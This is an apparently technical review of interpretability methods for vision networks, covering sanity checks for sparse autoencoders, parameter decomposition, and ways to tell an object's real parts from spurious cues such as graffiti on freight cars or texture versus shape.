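Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether autoencoders recover the right features on synthetic data whose true features were known. Each synthetic activation had 100 numbers and combined an average of 20 out of 3,200 random directions. They gave four autoencoder designs the correct dictionary size and sparsity.

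When some features were much more common than others, as in real networks, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance. Three recovered only 7 to 9% of the features, almost all of them common, while the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%, which fits the good results of Choi and colleagues on synthetic data. The other three recovered almost none, although they explained 67% of the variance.

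This matters for tracing because a rare feature may be an essential source. Few photographs contain an anchor, so a dictionary could miss the anchor feature and still reconstruct most activations well. The synthetic features were independent of one another, unlike features in photographs, so the percentages may not carry over to photographs.

#### Dictionaries with frozen parts

Korznikov and colleagues then compared ordinary autoencoders on real language models with three versions that had restricted training. The first had a frozen decoder, so its dictionary directions stayed random. The second had a random, fixed encoder. The third, called "soft-frozen", let each dictionary direction move but kept its cosine similarity with its random starting point at 0.8 or higher.

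For one design in the middle of Gemma-2-2B, the average scores over three runs were:

| Autoencoder | Explained variance | Finding a concept with one entry | Targeted editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Random guessing would score 0.5 at finding a concept. The editing test changes one fact, such as which country Paris is in, and checks whether other facts about Paris stay the same. On automated interpretability, the soft-frozen version scored 0.88 and the fully trained one scored 0.90.

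These results are a serious warning about benchmarks, but calling the soft-frozen version "random" overstates its handicap. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to a useful direction at right angles to that starting point, which is high in a space of 2,304 dimensions. The encoder was also free to learn. But the directions' freedom to move doesn't fully explain the results. When the researchers tightened the limit to 0.95, which reduces the possible similarity to the useful direction to about 0.31, the editing score fell only to 0.68.

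The fully trained dictionaries also beat the handicapped ones more often than the headline result suggests. They explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons, which covered several layers, models and designs, and were significantly better at finding concepts in 21 and at editing in 20. The reasonable conclusion is that a benchmark score means little unless it is compared with a handicapped dictionary's score.

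A dictionary can also reconstruct activations well long before its features stabilize. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared language-model dictionaries trained on less data with reference dictionaries trained on 500 million activation vectors. Reconstruction was already close to the reference at 5 million vectors. But for one design on Gemma-2-2B, only 2% of the features had a strict match in the reference dictionary at 5 million vectors, and 29% at 50 million.

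### The same controls in vision

Vision researchers have so far tried only parts of these controls. In a small test, Korznikov and colleagues compared existing autoencoders from four layers of CLIP with copies that had random weights. They selected features that fired on fewer than 0.1% of inputs and showed photographs from four levels of activation. Some trained features at layers 3 and 9 looked more coherent than the random ones, but many at layers 5 and 7 were ambiguous. They gave no scores. The comparison also tests the dictionary rather than the network, because CLIP itself was trained in both cases.

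In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) used untrained networks, though not autoencoders. For each of 162 vision models, they measured how similar its final representations of 22,248 photographs were to one another. They broke these similarities down into 50 non-negative dimensions per model and measured how consistently each dimension reappeared in the other models, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

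The scores ranged from almost 0 to 0.54. Dimensions from untrained networks, raw pixels and random noise scored near the bottom. People found no clear meaning in 78% of the dimensions that were most specific to one model, compared with 4% of those that recurred most. The recurring dimensions therefore seem to depend on training, not just on statistics that any network would pass on.

Recurrence still doesn't prove that a network uses a dimension, because different networks could preserve the same unused regularity. How much a dimension contributed to a model's similarities was also almost uncorrelated with how widely it recurred (0.01). A dictionary method that selects features by how well they reconstruct activations is therefore unlikely to favor the shared, readable ones.

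No one seems to have run a full vision version of Heap and colleagues' experiment yet, which would mean training and scoring autoencoders on an image network with random weights. This would take little compute compared with training the network. Without it, we don't know how much of a good interpretability score for a feature such as "green" or "stripes" comes from the photographs.

### Training a dictionary on the network's behaviour

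One remedy is to give the dictionary information about later layers while it is learning. In end-to-end training, researchers put the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ into the network in place of $x$ and run the remaining layers. The loss compares the two outputs:

$$\mathcal{L} = D\left(p(x), p(\hat{x})\right) + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

Here $p(x)$ is the network's class probabilities when it uses the original activation, $D$ measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, and the last term is the usual sparsity penalty. The dictionary no longer has to reconstruct anything that doesn't affect the output. For the boundary detector, a single entry for $A + B$ would be enough and would have a lower penalty than separate entries for $A$ and $B$.

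End-to-end training doesn't solve the colour-and-shape case. Both dictionaries preserve the output perfectly, so the sparsity penalty still favours merged entries. The reconstruction can also lead to the right output through later computations that the original activation wouldn't have triggered. Comparing later layers' activations as well as the output makes this less likely.

Transcoders use information from both sides of an MLP block, but they have these problems too. Suppose a block only rotates its inputs, and those inputs lie on a curve. A transcoder could divide the curve into segments and predict the rotated position of each one, although nothing in the network is specific to the curve. Chughtai and Bushnaq agree that ordinary transcoders have both this problem and the one with merged features, so the cross-layer transcoders trained on CLIP and DINO may have both.

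A more direct remedy for merged features is to decompose several layers together and penalise the number of connections between them. In the colour-and-shape example, the separate dictionary needs two connections and the merged one needs four. The separate dictionary then scores better overall if the researcher penalises connections heavily enough relative to active features.

Researchers can also build a guess about the structure into the method, as Fel, Jacobs and colleagues did when they trained dictionaries with blocks of directions. But it is hard to know in advance whether the guess is right.

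### Decomposing the weights

A more radical approach divides the network's weights, instead of its activations, into parts. The parts should add up to the original weights, each should be simple, and a few should be enough to reproduce the output on any one input. The parts that matter for an input then describe the computation itself.

In the colour-and-shape example, the next layer's weights divide naturally into a part that turns red into a fire-engine response and a part that turns square into a window response. No linear part can respond only to red squares, because the vectors for a red square and a blue circle have the same sum as those for a red circle and a blue square. A linear part that doesn't respond to the other three objects therefore can't respond to red squares either.

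*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) introduced a version of this approach that needs less compute and is less sensitive to its settings than the previous main method, but tested it only on small artificial models. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (Christensen and Smith, 2025) extended the method to GPT-2 Small and found parts related to concepts such as golf and basketball. By October 2026, *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) had decomposed a language model with 67 million parameters.

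That study also tested whether the supposedly unnecessary parts could be removed safely. An optimiser searched for the combination of removals that changed the model's output most. The KL divergence from the original output, where 0 means no change, was 0.83 after about 20 steps of searching and 40.2 after 320. The parts are therefore unnecessary under mild tests but not under stronger ones. The study lists vision models as future work.

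#### A first result on an image classifier

Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (2025), in *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*, had already tried a related method on vision. Instead of dividing the weights themselves, it looks for directions in which changing them affects some images strongly and others hardly at all:

1. Pair each image with another chosen at random, and measure the difference $D$ between the network's two outputs.
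2. Compute the gradient $\nabla_W D$, which shows how a small change to each weight would alter that difference.
3. Learn a set of directions in the space of weights, called subnetworks, such that a few of them can approximately rebuild each gradient.
4. For each subnetwork, find the images whose outputs it affects most.

The method almost perfectly recovered the known subnetworks in small artificial models. Chrisman and colleagues then divided one middle block of MobileNetV3-small, a compact convolutional classifier, into 100 subnetworks. The error in rebuilding the gradients was 23%, and 40% of the subnetworks were dead. Some of the others affected how the model processed images with particular animal faces, colours, backgrounds or objects.

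The researchers call these results primarily qualitative. They used little compute, chose most settings arbitrarily and highlighted ten favourite examples. The subnetworks were also harder to interpret than those from a small language model, even though the error was higher for the language model, at 40%. The lists of images show when a subnetwork matters but not which earlier features it combines, so the method cannot yet trace a boat detector to hull and sail detectors. It also relies on gradients, which describe only the effects of small changes to the weights.

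### An order for the checks

The cheapest checks come first, because a feature that fails them may not be worth tracing. Each one rules out a different explanation for an apparently good feature:

1. **Retrain the dictionary** from different random starts and with more data. A feature that disappears may have been an accident of training.
2. **Train handicapped dictionaries** on the same activations, with a frozen encoder or frozen directions, and compare them on every metric separately. If they score as well, the score may reflect only the size of the dictionary and the freedom that remains in it. Korznikov and colleagues recommend several random starts here too.
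3. **Shuffle the labels or patches** and repeat the analysis. If equally convincing features appear, the method can find patterns in almost anything.
4. **Repeat the analysis on an untrained network** with the same architecture and similarly scaled weights. A feature that is just as clear there could come from the photographs and the architecture, without any learning. The trained network may still use it, so this is a reason to go on to the next test and not to discard the feature.
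5. **Ablate the feature** and measure both the output and the later feature it supposedly feeds, with a random direction of matched strength for comparison. If only the chosen direction has an effect, the feature is unlikely to be an unused regularity.
6. **Vary the feature's parts independently**, for instance colour while the shape stays fixed, and record the inputs of later units before their thresholds. If the effects simply add up, the dictionary may have merged features that the network keeps apart.
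7. **Repeat the ablations on a different collection of images**, in which the parts occur together less often. This tests whether a connection exists only because of coincidences in the first collection.

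## Telling an object's parts from cues that merely accompany it

A graffiti feature can pass every test of whether a network uses it to recognise freight cars. But graffiti isn't part of a freight car, and a classifier that relies on it may label a painted wall as a train.

### Graffiti, containers and wheels

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* describes such a circuit in a vision transformer trained on ImageNet labels. Features for containers, wheels and graffiti at layer 9 feed into a freight-car feature at layer 10. All three connections have the same form, so the researchers could identify graffiti as the shortcut only because they already knew that it is not part of a freight car.

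Some invented numbers show why the circuit can't settle the matter. Suppose the freight-car feature computes

$$\max(0,\; 2c + w + 3g - 2)$$

where $c$, $w$ and $g$ are 1 if the picture shows a container, wheels or graffiti, and 0 otherwise.

| Picture | Response |
|---|---|
| Freight car with graffiti | 4 |
| Freight car without graffiti | 1 |
| Wall with graffiti | 1 |
| Container on a quay | 0 |

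On the first picture, the response falls to 2 without the container, to 3 without the wheels and to 1 without the graffiti. Removing the graffiti has the largest effect, but this doesn't show whether graffiti is a part or an accompanying cue, because a real part could also have had the largest weight. The wall is more informative because it contains the cue without the object, like the empty sea in the boat example. The wall gets the same response as a clean freight car.

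### When a cue is enough by itself

*Spurious Features Everywhere* (Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues, 2022) defines the problem with two sets of images. Let $C_k$ be the images that contain an object of class $k$, and $S$ the images that contain the cue. The paper treats a spurious cue as a shortcut and calls it *harmful* if the cue alone is enough to make the network predict class $k$ on images in $S \setminus C_k$, which contain the cue but not the object. People use context too, so relying on a cue to some extent isn't necessarily a fault.

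A harmful cue can cause two kinds of error. It can lead classifiers to see an object that is absent, as when they label bird feeders without birds "hummingbird", a mistake that ordinary test accuracy may never reveal. It can also lead them to mistake one class for another. Fireboats and fountains both appear with jets of water, but the jets are more common in the fireboat photographs, so classifiers label many fountains as fireboats.

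Neuhaus and colleagues looked for such cues in a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial changes, because optimised images from such networks are easier to interpret. For each class, they multiplied the activations in the penultimate layer by the class's weights and looked for the directions in which the results varied most across the class's training images. One direction for "hummingbird" corresponded to feeders, which were clearly visible in about 15% of the training images.

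A person then reviewed ten directions per class, using an optimised image, five training photographs and heat maps for each direction. This took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours for all of ImageNet. After a second person checked the results, 322 spurious features remained, in 233 classes.

For 100 of these features, the researchers collected 75 photographs each that showed the cue but not the object. They measure a classifier's reliance on the cue by

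$$\text{AUC}_k = P\left(p_k(x_{\text{object}}) > p_k(x_{\text{cue}})\right)$$

which is the chance that a random photograph of the object gets a higher probability for class $k$ than a random cue-only photograph. A perfect score is 1, and the average over classes is called mAUC.

A vision transformer trained only on ImageNet's usual 1,000 classes scored 0.850. The same architecture scored 0.917 after first training on a larger version of ImageNet that has separate classes for bird feeders and flags. The researchers kept only photographs that at least two of four classifiers had mislabelled, so these scores don't measure how often a classifier errs on ordinary pictures of feeders or graffiti.

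### Removing one feature per class

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* used seven of these classes to test whether its circuits could locate a shortcut precisely enough to remove it. For each class, the researchers traced a circuit on a single photograph containing the cue, with three features per layer. They picked one spurious feature from the circuit by hand and ablated it. One of these features responded to graffiti, and the others responded to bird feeders (for hummingbirds), eucalyptus (koalas), water jets (fireboats), labels (hard discs), houses and rivers (gondolas), and tennis courts or players (rackets).

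| Network | ImageNet accuracy | mAUC, seven classes |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.849 | 0.854 |
| One feature ablated per class | 0.848 | 0.904 |
| SpuFix | 0.848 | 0.917 |

SpuFix, a method from Neuhaus and colleagues, subtracts a spurious direction's contribution from the class score whenever that contribution is positive. It uses all the training images of the class to find that direction in a new network. The original network ranked a cue-only photograph above a real one in 14.6% of comparisons. SpuFix reduced this to 8.3%. Ablating a single feature found in a single photograph reduced it to 9.6%, achieving about four fifths of SpuFix's improvement.

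This is good evidence that the selected features generalise beyond the photographs the researchers found them in. It is much weaker evidence that researchers can use the circuits to discover shortcuts, because they knew in advance which classes had shortcuts and what those were. They also didn't report what happens after ablating a real part, such as the wheels, or a random feature, so we can't tell how much of the gain is specific to the cue.

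The steady overall accuracy could hide a large drop in the seven classes. ImageNet's standard validation set has 50 photographs per class, so these classes make up only 350 of its 50,000 images. A fall of 0.001 in overall accuracy amounts to about 50 images. If all of these were in the seven classes, accuracy there would have fallen by about 14 percentage points. Separate accuracies for those classes would show whether the network still recognises a freight car without graffiti.

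### An automatic search for shortcuts

Chen and colleagues tried to find shortcuts without a list of suspects, using the global circuits they had read from cross-layer transcoders. Their reasoning is that a shortcut is something the network relies on even though it is often missing from pictures of the object. For each class, the search works as follows:

1. Find the target feature with the most influence on the class score.
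2. Pool photographs of the class from ImageNet and two other collections, LVIS and Visual Genome.
3. Count how often each earlier feature fires on the same photographs as the target.
4. Flag the features that have a high global weight to the target but rarely fire with it.

A feature that often fires with the target counts as *causal* if it has a high weight. If it has a low weight, it counts as *non-discriminative*, meaning that it doesn't help the network tell the class from others. In a transformer trained on ImageNet, the search flagged graffiti for "freight car" and bird feeders for "hummingbird", the same cues that Neuhaus and colleagues had found.

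The researchers describe this as the first attempt, to their knowledge, to uncover spurious correlations without domain knowledge. But the rule measures how often a cue appears, which isn't the same as whether it belongs to the object. Suppose four features all have a high weight to "freight car":

| Feature | Fires with "freight car" | Verdict of the rule | Is it part of the object? |
|---|---|---|---|
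| Container | Often | Causal | Yes |
| Graffiti | Rarely | Spurious | No |
| Rails | Often | Causal | No |
| Open side door | Rarely | Spurious | Yes |

The rule gets the first two right and the last two wrong. Rails are the more serious case because classifiers are most likely to rely on cues that nearly always accompany the object. The older classifier that recognised boats by water and trains by rails would have passed this test. Pooling three collections helps only if they differ in how often the cue appears with the object, and photographs of trains will show rails in all three.

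The definition of the weights also complicates the search for rare cues with high weights. The global weight includes a factor for how often the two features fire together, so it is already lower for a rare cue. The two frequencies come from different sets of images, so a cue can still be high on one measure and low on the other. Using the raw weight would separate reliance from frequency more cleanly, but would bring back the interference between unrelated features.

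Chen and colleagues acknowledge that people still have to interpret the concepts. Their published examples cover two classes with known answers, so the rate of false alarms is unclear. The search can produce a shortlist without domain knowledge, which is useful when there are thousands of features, but someone who knows about trains has to decide which items on it are shortcuts.

### Waterbirds on land

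Chen and colleagues also tested whether circuits could help remove a shortcut. The Waterbirds dataset mostly shows landbirds against land and waterbirds against water, so a classifier can do well in training by using the background. They started with a linear classifier on CLIP's last layer. It correctly classified 98% of landbirds on land but only 48% of waterbirds on land.

They traced one circuit from training images with water backgrounds, $C_{\text{water}}$, and another from images with land backgrounds, $C_{\text{land}}$. Features found in both should describe the birds, and features found in only one should describe the background. They therefore ablated

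$$(C_{\text{water}} \cup C_{\text{land}}) \setminus (C_{\text{water}} \cap C_{\text{land}})$$

by setting these features to their means. The accuracies were:

| Intervention | Landbirds on land | Waterbirds on land |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.98 | 0.48 |
| Random features | 1.00 | 0.22 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.99 | 0.53 |
| BatchTopK autoencoder | 0.97 | 0.56 |
| SpLiCE | 0.97 | 0.60 |
| Cross-layer transcoder | 0.95 | 0.71 |

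The paper's headline gain of 11.0% is an 11-point lead over SpLiCE, an earlier method in which a person chooses land concepts, such as "bamboo" and "forest", to remove. The gain over no intervention is 23 points.

The random control rules out that ablating any features would help. However, removing random features made the classifier predict "landbird" more often, so ablation can bias it towards one class. Some of the transcoder's gain may come from a bias towards "waterbird", which would also explain why accuracy on landbirds fell from 98% to 95%. Both reported groups have land backgrounds. Results for landbirds on water would help to distinguish better recognition from such a bias, as would a comparison with lowering the classifier's threshold for "waterbird".

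This method selects individual features automatically, but someone first has to suspect that the network relies on the background and sort the training images by it. The method can also remove the wrong features. Most birds over water in the training images are waterbirds, so a feature for webbed feet might appear only in the water circuit, and the rule would then remove it as background.

### Parts in the wrong places

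A real part can also act as a mere cue. Wheels belong to a bicycle, but a network that detects bicycles only by their wheels would also label a pile of wheels a bicycle. To find out whether a network recognises the object or just its parts, researchers need to test how the parts are arranged separately from whether they are present.

Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, built networks that can't use arrangement beyond a small patch. Their BagNets are versions of ResNet-50 with receptive fields of only 9, 17 or 33 pixels. The network scores each patch for every class and averages the scores:

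$$\text{score}_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_k \cdot h(x_i)$$

Here $h(x_i)$ is the feature vector of patch $i$, and $w_k$ contains the weights for class $k$. Rearranging the patches doesn't change the average. Five unconnected wheels would therefore count as stronger evidence for "bike" than an ordinary photograph of a bicycle.

With 33-pixel patches, BagNet's top five answers included the correct class for 87.6% of ImageNet photographs. With 17-pixel patches, the figure was 80.5%, about the same as AlexNet's. Examining the patches also revealed that BagNets used shortcuts. They often identified the tench, a large fish, by fingers against a greenish background, because anglers like to pose with their catch.

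BagNets show that a network can do well on ImageNet while making little use of how the parts of an image are arranged, but not that ordinary networks ignore arrangement. So Brendel and Bethge tested VGG-16, an ordinary convolutional network, on scrambled images that kept the texture of the originals but lost their global shapes. Its accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%, while people found the task much harder. But the scrambling algorithm builds each image to match statistics of a network's hidden activations, so it is likely to preserve what a network such as VGG-16 responds to.

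A second test compared the effects of covering several separate regions of a photograph one at a time with the effect of covering them all together. In a BagNet, the separate effects add up to the joint effect. This was nearly true of VGG-16 for regions more than about 30 pixels apart, but less true of deeper and more accurate networks, which seem to combine information over longer distances.

#### Scrambling features instead of pixels

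The simplest way to scramble a photograph is to cut it into tiles and shuffle them, but the cuts also damage the parts and create sharp edges that no camera would record. Farahat, Effenberger and Vinck (2023), in *A novel feature-scrambling approach reveals the capacity of convolutional neural networks*, avoided this by shuffling the network's features:

1. Train a base network whose receptive fields are too small to cover a whole object, then freeze it.
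2. Run an image through it and move its feature vectors to different positions.
3. Pass the shuffled features to a second network that can combine information from the whole image.
4. Compare the result with that for unshuffled features.

The experiments used ImageNet, photographs of animals and a set of line drawings. With unshuffled features, the second network improved accuracy a lot on the drawings when the base network's receptive fields were small, but only a little on the photographs. When the second network had trained on shuffled features, the improvement disappeared for both sets of photographs and shrank for the drawings. A version of the second network that couldn't combine neighbouring positions barely helped, so most of the original gain came from spatial relations rather than extra layers.

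Shuffling affected some classes much more than others. For each class, the researchers divided the network's $F_1$ score after shuffling by its score before. With 11-pixel fields, the ratio ranged from 0.05 to 0.91 across ImageNet classes that the network had recognised reliably. Zebras and brain corals, which have distinctive surfaces, were among the least affected, while electric locomotives, water towers and horse carts were among the most.

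Whether the network needs the parts in the right arrangement is therefore a question to ask separately for each class. The locomotive result makes it plausible that arrangement matters for freight cars, but that would need its own test. The experiment also shows what convolutional networks can learn when researchers add a second network for the purpose, which may differ from what an existing classifier does. Even for the drawings, increasing the base network's receptive fields beyond 47 pixels helped little, so the useful features each covered at most 4–5% of the image. This suggests the network learned the layout of medium-sized pieces more than the outline of the whole object.

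### A cat with an elephant's skin

The best-known evidence on whether networks recognise shapes comes from Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. They first tested networks on silhouettes and edge drawings, and the networks did much worse than people. But the networks had been trained on photographs, so they may have failed because the pictures looked unfamiliar rather than because the texture was missing.

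The researchers therefore made 1,280 images in which shape and texture disagreed, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. They used style transfer, which repaints one picture with the texture of another. People and networks then assigned each image to one of 16 categories. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time and ResNet-50 only 22.1%.

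When an image's shape and texture indicated different objects, GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1) chose the shape 31.2% of the time. Researchers traced curve detectors and a car detector that responds to wheels below windows in this same network. The two findings are compatible because a network can have a well-built shape circuit and still classify by texture when the two conflict.

Convolution itself doesn't seem to cause the preference for texture. Geirhos and colleagues repainted each ImageNet image in the style of a random painting, so that texture no longer predicted the class. A ResNet-50 trained on these images chose shape over texture 81% of the time. BagNets limited to 9-pixel patches reached 70.0% top-five accuracy on ordinary ImageNet but only 10.0% on the repainted version, even after training on it, which suggests that small patches of the repainted images didn't contain enough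 information to identify the class.

### How the design changed the answer

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, object to three features of the cat-and-elephant design. The borrowed textures also carried colour and bits of contour. The textures covered the background as well as the object, which gave the texture class more of the picture. Participants answered by clicking icons that showed outlines, which may have steered them towards shape.

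Burgert and colleagues removed one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They shuffled tiles in a 3 by 3 grid to disrupt global shape and in a 6 by 6 grid to disrupt local shape. To reduce texture, they smoothed surfaces with a filter that preserves edges, and to remove colour, they converted the image to grey. The test used 50 photographs from each of 16 categories, and 20 people took part. This time they chose from a list of names instead of icons. The table shows accuracy as a share of that on the original photographs:

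| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.965 | 0.763 | 0.979 | 0.999 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 0.832 | 0.276 | 0.795 | 0.924 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 0.943 | 0.618 | 0.867 | 0.948 |
| Vision transformer | 0.930 | 0.636 | 0.921 | 0.977 |
| CLIP transformer | 0.959 | 0.758 | 0.949 | 0.984 |

The basic ResNet-50 lost far more accuracy when the small tiles moved than when texture faded. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks rely mainly on local shape and aren't inherently biased towards texture.

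One network can produce both this result and the earlier study's, because the conflict design measures which cue wins when the two disagree, while the removal design measures whether the network can still classify correctly without one of them. Suppose a classifier adds 3 points to a class for matching texture and 2 for matching shape. A picture of an ordinary cat gets 5 points for "cat". If the cat is given an elephant's skin, the picture gets 3 points for "elephant" and 2 for "cat", so texture wins every time. If the texture is removed instead, "cat" still has 2 points and every other class has none, so accuracy doesn't fall.

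The removal design has problems too, because the changes weren't equally strong. In a separate check with similar settings, the 6 by 6 shuffle left only 18% of an image's shape, by the researchers' measure, while the smoothing filter left 52% of its texture. The difference between 0.276 and 0.795 therefore partly reflects the more thorough removal of shape. Shuffling also creates artificial edges, a limitation that Burgert and colleagues acknowledge.

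Comparisons within a column are safer because every model was tested on the same image changes. The modern training recipe more than doubled ResNet-50's score under the 6 by 6 shuffle without changing the architecture. The transformer trained on labels did no better than that ResNet-50 when global shape was disrupted and only slightly better when local shape was, so these results don't suggest that transformers inherently rely more on shape.

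"Local shape" is also an imprecise name for what the 6 by 6 shuffle removes. Each tile is about 37 pixels wide, so shuffling breaks contours that cross tiles and also moves intact pieces out of place. The test can't distinguish the effect of a damaged wheel from that of a misplaced one, the distinction Farahat and colleagues wanted to make by shuffling features.

#### Showing each cue alone

*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) adds two objections to how the conflict design is scored. A network that recognises 8% of the shapes and 2% of the textures gets the same shape share as one that recognises 80% and 20%. Limiting the answers to a few categories can also turn a wrong answer into a right one. A network whose first choice is "rabbit" and second is "cat" gets credit for recognising a cat if rabbits aren't on the list. When Kim and colleagues allowed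 all of ImageNet's classes, convolutional networks identified the shape in only 4% of the conflict images and the texture in 21%.

Their alternative shows shape and texture in separate pictures, with 300 source images for each of 20 classes. If the correct label is in position $r_i$ in the network's ranking for picture $i$, its sensitivity to the cue is

$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{r_i}$$

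A correct label in second place contributes 0.5, and one in hundredth place contributes 0.01. Texture preference is the texture sensitivity divided by the sum of both sensitivities. For ResNet-50, it was 0.49 on the new pictures and 0.77 on the conflict images.

The 0.49 is less decisive than it appears. Kim and colleagues chose ten classes that people recognise mainly by shape, such as hourglasses, and ten that they recognise mainly by texture, such as strawberries, so the balance between the two scores depends on how easy each set of classes is. The pictures also never put the cues in conflict, so the number measures how well the network recognises each cue, which isn't quite the same as a preference for one of them.

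None of these designs can show whether a texture is a shortcut. A zebra's stripes are a texture, but they are part of the zebra. A cue with a clear shape can also lie outside the object, as an angler's fingers do in a photo of a fish. A researcher who finds that a feature depends on texture still has to determine whether that texture belongs to the object.

### Shortcuts that nobody suspected

Testing for graffiti or land backgrounds requires someone to think of them first. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanations help when nobody has thought of the cue. They trained networks on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs, after adding a cue (a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background) to every training image of one class. They counted a network as relying on the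 cue if adding it to other images made the network predict that class more than 85% of the time.

The researchers tested heat maps of important pixels, TCAV scores for named concepts, and rankings of the training images that most influenced a prediction. When the researchers knew which cue to look for, heat maps and TCAV could reveal the tag and the stripes but were less effective for the blur. On ordinary images without the cue, none of the methods reliably distinguished a network with a shortcut from a normal one. Heat maps also highlighted the tag in networks that didn't rely on it.

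They then asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Only some of the participants had been told about possible shortcuts. The median answers were:

| Explanation | Normal network, not told | Shortcut network, not told | Shortcut network, told |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat maps | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 |
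| None | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Only people who had been told about the shortcuts and had TCAV scores clearly rejected the faulty network. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods is effective for people who don't know the cue. Uninformed people with heat maps or TCAV did rate the faulty network one point lower than the normal one, but their median rating of 3 was noncommittal and wouldn't stop anyone from using the classifier. A reply, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), proposes a different way to score explanations and argues that some of them may detect unknown shortcuts.

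Sparse features may work better here than TCAV, which needs concepts named in advance. Neuhaus and colleagues used a different decomposition, but their reviewers found graffiti and bird feeders without a list of expected cues, which suggests that open-ended inspection can work. The method is still best suited to cues that look like objects, and nobody knows how many shortcuts the reviewers missed.

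Tracing single images is riskier because a hospital-tag feature doesn't fire on an X-ray without a tag, so it won't appear in that image's circuit. A global circuit could still contain it, which is a good reason to search the weights, as Chen and colleagues do. A fair test would follow the design of Adebayo and colleagues. Researchers would plant a cue, train the dictionary, and show the features with the most influence on each class to people who don't know what the cue is. The test should also include normal networks, to count false alarms, and a cue with no obvious outline, such as blur.

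Finding the feature would not show whether it is part of the object or only accompanies it. Adebayo and colleagues say that deciding whether a signal is spurious ultimately requires domain expertise. Almost anyone can see that graffiti isn't part of a freight car, but it may take a radiologist to tell whether a bright patch on an X-ray is a sign of arthritis or a mark left by the scanner.
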